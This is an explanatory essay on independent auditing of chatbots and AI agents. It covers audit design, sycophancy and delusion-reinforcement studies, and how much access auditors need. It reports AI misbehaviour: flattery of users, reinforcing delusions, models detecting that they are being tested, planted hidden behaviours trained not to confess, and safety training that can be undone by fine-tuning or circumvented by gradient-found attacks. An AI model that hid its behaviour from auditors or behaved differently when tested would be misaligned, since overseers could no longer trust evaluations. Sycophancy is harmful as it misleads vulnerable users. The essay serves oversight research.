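# Auditing general-purpose AI systems from outside: data access and measured outcomes

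## What an outside audit is and who carries one out

In an outside audit of an AI system, people separate from the company that built it check the system against stated expectations. Accountants do much the same with company books, and inspectors with nursing homes and cars. In AI the practice is newer and looser. Researchers and reporters first tried it on software that ranks or recommends, such as search engines and social media feeds, and most of what auditors know about method comes from that work. General-purpose AI systems are products, such as chatbots and agents, that run on a model able to do many kinds of tasks. They are harder to audit because a private company holds nearly all the records, the product changes often, and every user has a different conversation.

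*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against explicit expectations. The assessment aims at accountability, so that its result can bear on a real decision about the system. A study of a toy algorithm that researchers trained themselves does not qualify because it has no real target, though a widely used open-source model can stand in for a closed product. A paper about fairness in the abstract does not qualify either, because it has no link to accountability. Independence is the loosest condition, since it requires only operational separation from the engineers, which a team inside the company can have. An outside audit is narrower because the company's employees cannot carry it out.

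Benchmarks, red teaming and internal reviews are related activities that people sometimes call audits, and an audit can use the evidence they produce. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Judging a product by its scores also requires a standard for what that product should achieve. In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail. One success proves that the failure is possible, but doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter it. In an internal review, a company checks itself, which creates a conflict of interest. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation campaigns.

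Certification ends in a mark of approval. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, explain that under the EU AI Act a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment and a CE label before it goes on the market. In some cases a "notified body", an independent organisation designated by a member state, examines the technical documents and development procedures. An audit can contribute to a certificate, but the certificate covers only the listed requirements and not harms missing from the list.

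*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as the general term and reserves "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work with deep access to non-public information. Most of the journalism and academic research that Birhane and colleagues count as auditing would not meet that standard. The wider usage fits the history better, because the people who developed the method had no privileged access.

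### From housing tests to platforms

Turner and James (2015), in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, trace the method to community audits of American housing in the 1950s. The National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) describes the basic design, which uses a matched pair of testers. One tester is white and the other is from a minority, but they have the same relevant characteristics on paper. Each goes to ask about a home and separately records what the agent said and offered. Since race is the only readily apparent difference between them, a consistent gap in treatment is evidence of discrimination.

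In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran the first national study of this kind, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas. HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) reports that the testers were 300 Black and 300 white homeseekers who answered newspaper advertisements. Turner and James write that it was not uncommon for agents to tell Black testers that nothing was available.

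Researchers argued for decades about how to interpret such results, and part of that argument applies to AI. Suppose white testers do better in 30% of pairs and minority testers do better in 12%. The "gross" measure of discrimination is 30%, and the "net" measure is the difference, 18%. The gross measure overstates discrimination if some of the differences are luck, such as when another customer took the flat between the two visits or the agent was in a hurry. To estimate the role of luck, researchers in the 2000 national study sent a third tester of the same race as one of the first two. They found that most, and perhaps all, of the treatment favouring minority testers was random. Chatbot auditors have the same problem, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question even when nothing else has changed.

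Economists and sociologists applied the design to hiring by sending employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) then proposed using it to study internet platforms, and outlined five designs: reading the code, asking users what they saw, collecting pages by script, running fake accounts, and recruiting real people as testers. They thought the last was the most promising. They argued that the code alone would often reveal little, because a ranking program's behaviour depends on the personal data it receives.

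Audits became more contentious when they moved online. Housing researchers wanted a rate for a whole market, so no single landlord mattered much to them. A platform audit names one company, which has lawyers and a reason to fight it. Housing testers also had a US Supreme Court ruling that their inquiries placed no improper burden on agents. Sandvig and colleagues had no such protection in 2014, and one of them had received legal advice that automated collection of web pages was almost certainly illegal under the US anti-hacking statute.

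Eight years later, Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and found that every scheme gave auditors some way to get confidential information. Outsiders who studied AI products mostly had no such access. They concluded that calls for more audits would achieve little unless somebody also settled how auditors choose targets, stay independent, get access, meet professional standards and have their findings acted on.

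### Who audits, and on what terms

The usual labels for auditors can mislead because researchers define them differently. If an AI company hires a consulting firm to examine its product, Birhane and colleagues class the firm as an internal auditor because it has a contract with the company it audits. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the same firm external and reserve "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire. Raji and colleagues note that others would call it a third party but still deny that it provides external oversight. It is safer to look at who chose the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor can demand.

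| Auditor | Who usually pays | What the auditor can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Universities and research funders | Usually nothing; the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a route to some platform data |
| Journalists | Readers, foundations, private donors | Nothing from the company; public records from government agencies |
| Non-profit evaluators and advocates | Foundations and donors | What the company agrees to, or what they win in court |
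| Paid audit firms | The company under audit | What the contract lists |
| Regulators | Taxpayers | Documents, interviews and tests, within their legal powers |

Auditors with weak powers have still achieved results. Birhane and colleagues judge that journalists' audits had the most impact of any group they examined, while the effect of academic audits was often unclear. The Markup, an American newsroom, recruited people to share what Facebook showed them and used the records to study discriminatory advertising. The American Civil Liberties Union, a non-profit, needed a legal settlement before its side could analyse Facebook's ad delivery system.

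Non-profits that test the most capable AI models depend more on the companies' goodwill. Brundage and colleagues write that companies typically grant these non-profits access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In the closest arrangements, an outsider called an embedded evaluator works inside the company with access to some of its internal systems.

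Auditors paid by a company may see more, but the company sets the terms. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, the auditors reviewed the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They argue that if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may function no differently from a company auditing itself. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and Cen and Alur note that the same auditor may not serve for more than ten years running.

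Regulators are the only auditors in the table who can compel answers and punish. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office examines documents, runs tests and interviews staff, and it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The questions regulators might ask a platform often go beyond data handling. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, gives the examples of whether a platform's algorithms disproportionately amplify COVID-19 misinformation and whether they recommend harmful content to children. Governments also employ testers who are not regulators. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

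### What there is to test

A recommender system selects and orders existing items for each user. Typically, the software gathers candidate posts or videos, uses past behaviour to predict how the user will respond to each, sorts them by a weighted score and shows the top of the list. It then records what the user clicked or watched, and those records shape the next list.

The order in which options are listed can by itself influence what people choose. Sandvig and colleagues describe SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960 and later opened to competitors' flights. Staff noticed that travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they chose sorting criteria that put American's own flights first. The company's president told Congress that the company had built the system for this advantage. In 1984 the regulator required every such system to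 disclose its sorting criteria to anyone who asked.

A chatbot composes its answer, and several other components stand between the user and the model. When someone types a message into the app, the software combines it with the conversation so far and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the company wrote and the user normally cannot see. It may also add search results or notes from earlier chats. Some products have a router that chooses which of several models will handle the message. The model, a very large set of numerical weights that the company fixed in training, then produces a reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness. As safeguards, the company trains the model to refuse certain requests and may use separate filters to block messages or replies. The company keeps logs of much of this process. In an agent, the model's output can also be a command, which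 the surrounding software carries out on a website or in a file.

Developers can also reach the model through its API, a programming interface that lets their own software send it text. The API is convenient for auditors because a script can send thousands of questions. But it usually leaves out the consumer app's system prompt, its memory and perhaps some filters, so results from the API may not hold for the app. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one part of a system in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole. Auditors' access ranges from seeing only the model's replies to seeing its weights.

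A feed auditor can count posts that already exist, but a chatbot generates new text, so its auditor must first decide how to classify each reply.

### Behaviour, exposure and outcome

An audit can collect three kinds of evidence. Behaviour is what a system does in response to a given input. Exposure is what it actually shows or tells its real users. Outcome is what then happens to people, such as a change in their beliefs, health, work or money. Good evidence of each kind exists for flattery by chatbots, which researchers call sycophancy.

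In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, one of the three sets of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers gave the models 2,000 posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault, and used another language model to classify the replies. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers picked these cases because the right answer was "you were wrong", so the rate cannot show how often people who use chatbots get undeserved support.

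That requires records of real use. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to pick out those in which people sought personal guidance. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9% of those conversations, 25% of the ones about relationships and 38% of the ones about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). These figures do not contradict the 51%, because the questions, models and tests differed. Anthropic's classifier looked for things like willingness to push back and praise in proportion to merit. The figures also date quickly, since Anthropic reports that its next model, Opus 4.7, had half its predecessor's rate in relationship guidance. Anthropic was measuring its own model, and an outsider would have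 needed the company's logs or enough users willing to hand over their own.

Neither figure shows whether flattery affects people. Cheng and colleagues measured its effects in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In one experiment described in the preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to flatter them or not. The non-flattering version is the comparator, the alternative against which the effect is measured. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so satisfaction scores would have wrongly favoured the flattering version. Willingness to repair the relationship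 was an intention, reported right after the conversation. Whether participants later apologised is a separate outcome that is harder to record.

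## Turning a concern into a measurable question

Most audits start with a worry, for example that a chatbot encourages people who are losing touch with reality. Before testing it, the auditor has to write an audit specification that defines the claim under test, the population of users, the unit to count, the metric, the comparator, and the threshold at which a result becomes a cause for concern. The unit might be a message, a conversation, a user or a user's week. The metric is the number the auditor calculates from those units, such as the share of conversations that contain a certain kind of reply.

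The auditor should settle all six before seeing any data, because these choices can decide the answer. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positives (people the tool wrongly marked as likely to reoffend) and concluded that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same risk in every group. The two sides could disagree even about the same data because they defined fairness differently, so an auditor who chose the definition after seeing the data could also choose the conclusion.

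Auditors measuring fairness can at least borrow a number from regulation, such as the American "four-fifths rule" for comparing different groups' success rates. Safety auditing has no such tradition, and Vadlamani and colleagues complain that much safety research assumes people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it.

### The risk-scenario procedure

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), written for the think tank interface, proposes a way to make concerns about social media feeds testable. The EU's Digital Services Act had already required large platforms to assess "systemic risks" such as harm to mental well-being, but Meßmer and Degeling thought these risks were too abstract to test as stated.

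The procedure has four steps. The audit team studies the platform and brings in people who know the risk, including users and groups it may affect. It then writes and ranks scenarios, chooses and carries out measurements, and reports the results. To write a scenario, the team answers five questions:

1. Whom does the harm affect?
2. What characterises these people?
3. What harm do they experience?
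4. How is the platform involved?
5. What is the wider effect on society?

Meßmer and Degeling base their main example on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of TikTok. In the example, a user in their early twenties is in a personal crisis, and the software behind the "For You" feed shows them too many videos about self-harm. The wider effect is a worsening mental health crisis among young adults.

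One concern can lead to many scenarios, so the team has to rank them. Meßmer and Degeling sort scenarios into high and normal priority based on how many people a harm affects, whether anyone can undo it, and what the platform already does about it. A scenario in which a feed promotes a fake medicine and a vulnerable young adult swallows it gets high priority, even if few people would swallow it. Some auditors instead multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. Meßmer and Degeling reject this because they think nobody can determine the probability objectively and that putting a number on someone's damaged self-esteem is borderline cynical.

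The team also ranks possible measurements by how much of the scenario each would detect and how difficult each would be to carry out. For TikTok, the auditors could set up accounts as 18- to 25-year-olds, scroll for an hour a day and pause on videos about depression. They would learn how fast the feed adapts, but little about whether it hurt anyone. They would also have to define "excessive". The five questions give an auditor a claim and a population, but no unit, comparator or threshold. Without these, two teams could test the same scenario and report incompatible numbers.

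### "This assistant reinforces delusions"

The same procedure works for chatbots, but more terms need defining. One example is the claim that an assistant reinforces delusions. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that a person keeps despite conflicting evidence. "Reinforces" could describe what the chatbot writes, which is behaviour, or mean that the user's belief grows stronger, which is an outcome. An auditor who has only transcripts of conversations with simulated users should make the claim only about the chatbot's behaviour.

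*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT and counted a reply as reinforcing a delusion if it treated a delusional premise as true, or introduced problematic ideas or pseudoscience. Two research assistants read every reply and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. Their scores for individual turns had a correlation of only 0.41 across the study's eight behaviours, so the written definitions left a lot to judgement. The second half of the delusion definition is also broad, because a reply full of pseudoscience would count even if the user had no delusion. An auditor with a narrower claim should score that half separately.

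The specification also has to define "this assistant" by naming the model, the interface and the dates, because behaviour can vary with each. Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 opening messages through ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each in the consumer app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns. ChatGPT-4o scored nearly twice as high on negative behaviours through the API as in the app. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. When the researchers tested the same API endpoint two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely.

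The choice of population matters even more. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. All 19 users showed it because the researchers had excluded logs without signs of delusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that they could lead the user to form distorted beliefs. The study mostly measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. Privacy restrictions also limited it to single transcripts, so it could have missed a delusion that grew over weeks of separate chats. The first study is useful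 for learning what a delusional spiral looks like, and the second for estimating how often ordinary use looks risky.

### Messages, conversations or users

Even with a fixed population and definition, the rate depends on the unit. Suppose that in one week 1,000 people have 10,000 conversations with a chatbot and receive 100,000 replies. Twenty of them voice a delusion, in 40 conversations that contain 800 replies. The chatbot reinforces the delusion in 120 replies, spread over 16 conversations with 10 users. These invented figures give six rates:

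| Unit | Rate in all use | Rate where the user voiced a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 120 of 100,000 (0.12%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Conversation | 16 of 10,000 (0.16%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| User, over one week | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

All six are correct. The company could truthfully announce 0.12% and a critic could truthfully announce 50%.

Real figures diverge in the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The user rate is higher because one person sends many messages and most of them are unremarkable. Kirgis and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive as saying that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week. These figures don't measure how ChatGPT answered those users.

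Two rates can differ in definition as well as unit. OpenAI reports signs of suicidal thinking in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages. But the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs.

The result also depends on whose messages the auditor counts. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), an analysis of the conversations that Moore and colleagues describe, found that 15.3% of the humans' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. Pooling them gives about 22%, which describes neither group, so the chatbots' figure is the relevant one for a claim about the assistant.

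For delusions, there is a good case for counting whole conversations rather than single messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that the company's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but its safeguards may fail many messages later. OpenAI also says that signs of risk can be spread across messages, so a grader who reads one message at a time may miss them. Averages over a conversation can hide when responses occur. In the app, Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to outside help at very similar overall rates but at different points. ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn, which may do little to help someone who gets worse much later in the conversation.

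The rate of failures per conversation depends on length, because a longer conversation has more chances to go wrong. If every reply had an independent 2% chance of reinforcing a delusion, about a third of 20-reply conversations and 87% of 100-reply conversations would contain at least one such reply. An auditor who compares two products by conversation should therefore hold length constant.

### Choosing a comparator and a threshold

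To interpret a rate of 40%, an auditor needs something to compare it with. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) put each simulated user through two conversations, one with a delusion and one with the same distress but no delusion. Both began with the same opening turns. With delusions present, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed them in fewer than 5% of turns, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller models in 53–61%. Without delusions, every model scored below 6%.

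That last result is of limited value because a chatbot can hardly confirm a delusion the user never mentions. A better comparison is how often the models directed users to professional or social support, because that was appropriate in both versions. Delusional framing made them do so up to 4.5 times less often, even though they recognised distress about equally often. This is good evidence that the delusion itself changed how some models responded.

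Auditors can also compare models with each other. In an August 2026 study, Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran 157 simulated users against 77 model variants. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so the figures can be used to rank models but not to estimate how often this happens among the public. Transluce also tested the older models only through the API.

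Past conversations can be a misleading baseline for a new model if they were chosen because they went badly. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported harm, stopped each one at a user's message, and had newer models write the next reply. Every model had lower rates of delusional and sycophantic behaviour than the original chatbots. But GPT-4o, which had produced most of the original conversations, also did substantially better when the researchers reran it. Because the conversations were selected for going badly, a second attempt will tend to look better even if the model has not improved. Missing system prompts and memory may also explain some of the difference. The rerun GPT-4o is therefore a fairer baseline for a new model than the original replies.

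The threshold is the hardest choice to defend, because there is no accepted rate of delusion reinforcement. Under a zero threshold, a model could fail because of a single reply that experts disagree about. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether its models' responses were desirable, they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. One solution is to treat any confirmed encouragement of self-harm as a failure and set a maximum rate for milder behaviour.

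With these choices made, the concern might become the following test. Simulated adults who voice a fixed false belief have 20-turn conversations with the default model in the assistant's app during a stated fortnight. In what share of the conversations does at least one reply treat the belief as true, and is that share more than ten percentage points higher than for a named rival in the same test? The ten-point threshold is a judgement, so the auditor should publish the reasons for it with the specification.

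### How chatbots and agents differ from feeds

Several of these choices are easier for someone auditing a feed. The auditor can label a video once and count it every time it appears, or search TikTok every day for a month to estimate how much self-harm content the platform carries. An outsider auditing a chatbot cannot search other people's private conversations with it.

Feeds also have a fairly natural comparator, the same posts in chronological order. Twitter kept a control group out of its personalised timeline when it introduced the feature in 2016. For a chatbot, the alternative varies with the person and the task, and might be a search engine, a friend, a doctor or nothing.

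Averages can also mislead because they combine different kinds of use. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software use the same model very differently. Sharma and colleagues found that the risk of disempowerment, which includes distorted beliefs, was concentrated in non-technical subjects such as relationships and health. If programmers doubled their use of a chatbot, its overall rate of disempowerment risk would fall even if nothing improved for users in distress. An auditor should therefore report rates by type of use.

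The same model may also be used in many products from other companies. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a finding that over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. Applying a finding about the model to a therapy app built on it would be the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues describe.

Agents complicate the choice of population, because they can harm people who are not their users. Meßmer and Degeling already advised feed auditors to look beyond the user base, but an agent can harm non-users more directly. It might reject a job applicant or delete a colleague's file, and the applicant may never learn that an agent was involved. Chatbots can already affect non-users almost as directly. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude wrote complete romantic messages that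 users appeared to send word for word. The recipients would not appear in any sample of users. For an agent, it makes more sense to count its actions and the people they affect than to count its replies.

### Should auditors check processes instead?

Given these difficulties, some researchers think outcomes are too diffuse to be the main thing auditors or regulators enforce. Raman, Shen and colleagues make this argument about fairness in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. What counts as fair depends on the context, and the company that supplies a general-purpose model often doesn't know how others will use it. They therefore think a fixed requirement on outputs, such as a maximum gap between groups, makes little sense. They want suppliers to disclose who receives their models, and companies that build products on those models to share information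 about users and run rigorous evaluations.

Auditors who check processes ask whether a company did such things. They can ask the same questions about many uses, and the evidence is often already documented. The argument for checking processes is strongest for a supplier whose model is built into other firms' products. It is weaker for a company that runs its own chatbot, since that company can examine how people use it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Raman and colleagues also want product companies to measure results, but they object to fixing in advance what the results must be.

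Process checks are not enough, because a company can follow its process and still release a product that behaves badly. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. It also said it would add non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future releases. An auditor who had checked only whether OpenAI ran its standard tests on the earlier version might have found no problem. The 27% result shows a weakness that OpenAI later thought worth fixing, though it does not measure performance in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose cases that were likely to cause failures.

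Meßmer and Degeling feared a similar result under the Digital Services Act. They expected the paid auditors to check mainly whether platforms had carried out and documented their risk assessments, not whether the assessments were any good. They called the danger "audit-washing", in which a platform uses an audit to legitimise its practices.

Aviation is a more ambiguous case. Davis and colleagues describe mandatory audits of how an aircraft's parts work together, yet two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Investigators blamed control software that went into service without adequate review and pilots' lack of training in handling its errors. A demanding audit regime failed to stop a bad process, so the crashes are stronger evidence against trusting the paperwork than against good processes.

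Companies can defeat outcome checks too. If an auditor tracks self-harm content through certain hashtags, the platform can ban those hashtags, and the measured rate will fall even though users keep posting the content under new ones.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) recommend interviewing the people responsible for a system about how they built and run it, and inspecting its data, models and test results. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't establish that better processes cause better outcomes, which would take long-term studies across several fields. Until someone does those studies, an auditor who wants to know whether a company's chatbot reinforces delusions has to test the chatbot. If it does, the auditor can use the company's records to find out why.

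## How much access an audit needs

An auditor could run the delusion test described above with ordinary user accounts. Other questions require more access, such as whether a model still contains dangerous information that its safety training trained it to withhold, or whether a company ignored its own test results. Companies rarely give deep access willingly, so it helps to know which questions need it.

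### From the chat window to the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access into several kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and read the outputs. The auditor can measure how often the model fails in a well-chosen sample of conversations, but cannot prove that it never fails, however many good replies it gives. If a model answers a certain question dangerously once in 1,000 attempts on average, an auditor who asks it 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing a dangerous answer.

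Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, often the probability it gave to each possible next word. The auditor can then calculate how likely a particular dangerous reply is, without waiting for it to appear. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how small changes to an input or a weight would change the output. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further) to see what it can do. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor runs such analyses on the company's servers but can't copy the weights.

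Outside-the-box access means access to information about the system, such as its code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Documents might show that the company knew about a fault before release, which nobody could learn from the weights. An auditor can have this kind of access without access to the weights, or the reverse.

Even a company's own teams, who have the deepest access, don't see everything. Vadlamani and colleagues note that real users often run into behaviour that controlled tests may not produce. Anyone can examine models with published weights, such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek, but the weights don't show how people use the models.

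### What auditors gain by looking inside

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the audit mostly finds faults that somebody thought to look for. It could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. The auditor also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so if a filter blocks a dangerous answer, the auditor doesn't learn what the model would have written. Asking the model to explain an answer helps little, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

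White-box access solves some of these problems. With gradients, a program can search efficiently for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this kind of search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. Fine-tuning is useful because a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training and reveal capabilities that the training had suppressed.

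Activations could even provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor might worry that a chatbot adjusts its answers to the user's politics. With transcripts alone, the auditor can report only that they found no examples. Casper and colleagues point out that it would be stronger evidence if a classifier could not predict from the activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. Auditors should rarely expect this result, since a capable chatbot's activations will usually encode what the user has just said.

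How much these tools help in practice is less clear. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied passages for the target to continue. White-box tools did worse, and one that pushed the model's activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

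This result counts against the idea that more access always means a better audit, but the black-box tools included options that consumer apps don't offer, such as writing the start of the model's reply. The investigator was also one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence a tool had given it, so a better investigator might learn more from the activations. Even the best tools helped little with models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then been trained most strongly not to confess.

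The case for white-box access is stronger when a model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model's output mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, while readings of its activations suggested that it had detected a possible test 6.5% of the time. Such readings can be wrong, but an outsider who sees only the model's output cannot make them. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for AI companies and so has an interest in the matter, wants outside evaluators to get whatever access the company's own evaluators used.

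### Why companies resist

Companies have several reasons to refuse auditors access, most obviously that someone could copy the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that even ordinary API access has let people extract training data and train cheaper imitations on a model's outputs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that activations and gradients might let someone reconstruct parts of it. An evaluator who works for several companies could also carry know-how from one to another.

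Leaks could also harm the public. To measure a model's capabilities, evaluators may need a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, which a malicious evaluator could use to plan a cyberattack. Leaked notes on how to get past a company's filters would help attackers. Training data can include personal information, so sharing it raises privacy problems. Someone at the company also has to set up and supervise the access.

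*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to a draft EU requirement that companies give evaluators "non-restrictive" access, engineering support and computing budgets on request. It argues that the requirement goes far beyond current norms, and that the EU should also recognise outside research and bug bounties, which don't need such access.

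These risks are real, but they don't justify refusing all deeper access. Casper and colleagues describe ways for auditors to study a model while its weights stay on the company's servers, and suggest that employees who move to competitors may be a bigger source of leaks than auditors. They also mention that companies may have a less respectable motive for refusing, since a deeper audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management and make them legally liable. Privacy is a better reason to restrict access to users' conversations than to activations from an auditor's own test questions.

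### Whether more queries can replace access

If a company refuses to open the model, an auditor might be able to make up for it with more testing. Goyal and colleagues developed a seven-step method for finding out when this works:

1. Choose the property that the auditor wants to measure.
2. Choose a score for how well the auditor measures it.
3. Design a probe, a small neural network that turns what the auditor can see into an estimate.
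4. List the auditor's resources and several amounts of each.
5. Train and test the probe with every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat with other probe designs and keep the best result for each combination.
7. Find the combinations that give equally good results.

If many queries with shallow access do as well as a few with deep access, the auditor can trade one for the other. Goyal and colleagues varied the level of access, the amount of data, and the number of parameters in the probe, which they call "compute". They tried the method on three tasks.

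The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. They scored it by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from deeper access makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor can already see. An auditor who simply compared the two averages would cut the sampling error about fivefold by going from 4 queries to 100.

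In the second task, a dishonest company runs a different input through its model and reports the result as the answer to the auditor's query. The researchers simulated this with another 1,500 small classifiers, choosing substitute inputs that gave the opposite decision with similar confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC differs from the share of correct verdicts, which also depends on how suspicious an answer must look before the auditor flags it.

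When the probe had access only to the final decision, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries, because a yes or no alone doesn't reveal which input produced it. Access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average. Hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, helped further. The one nearest the output added 0.06 and the one nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the AUROC to about 0.69. Going beyond about 100 queries per model added little. A company willing to fake answers might also fake the hidden layers, but Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder.

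The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and instructions that the probe could not see told the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 labelled transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, they averaged 0.98, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less.

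The difference between 0.92 and 0.90 is small and didn't hold for every model. For Mistral, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. The reply text alone gave 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, so an access rule based on one model may be wrong for another.

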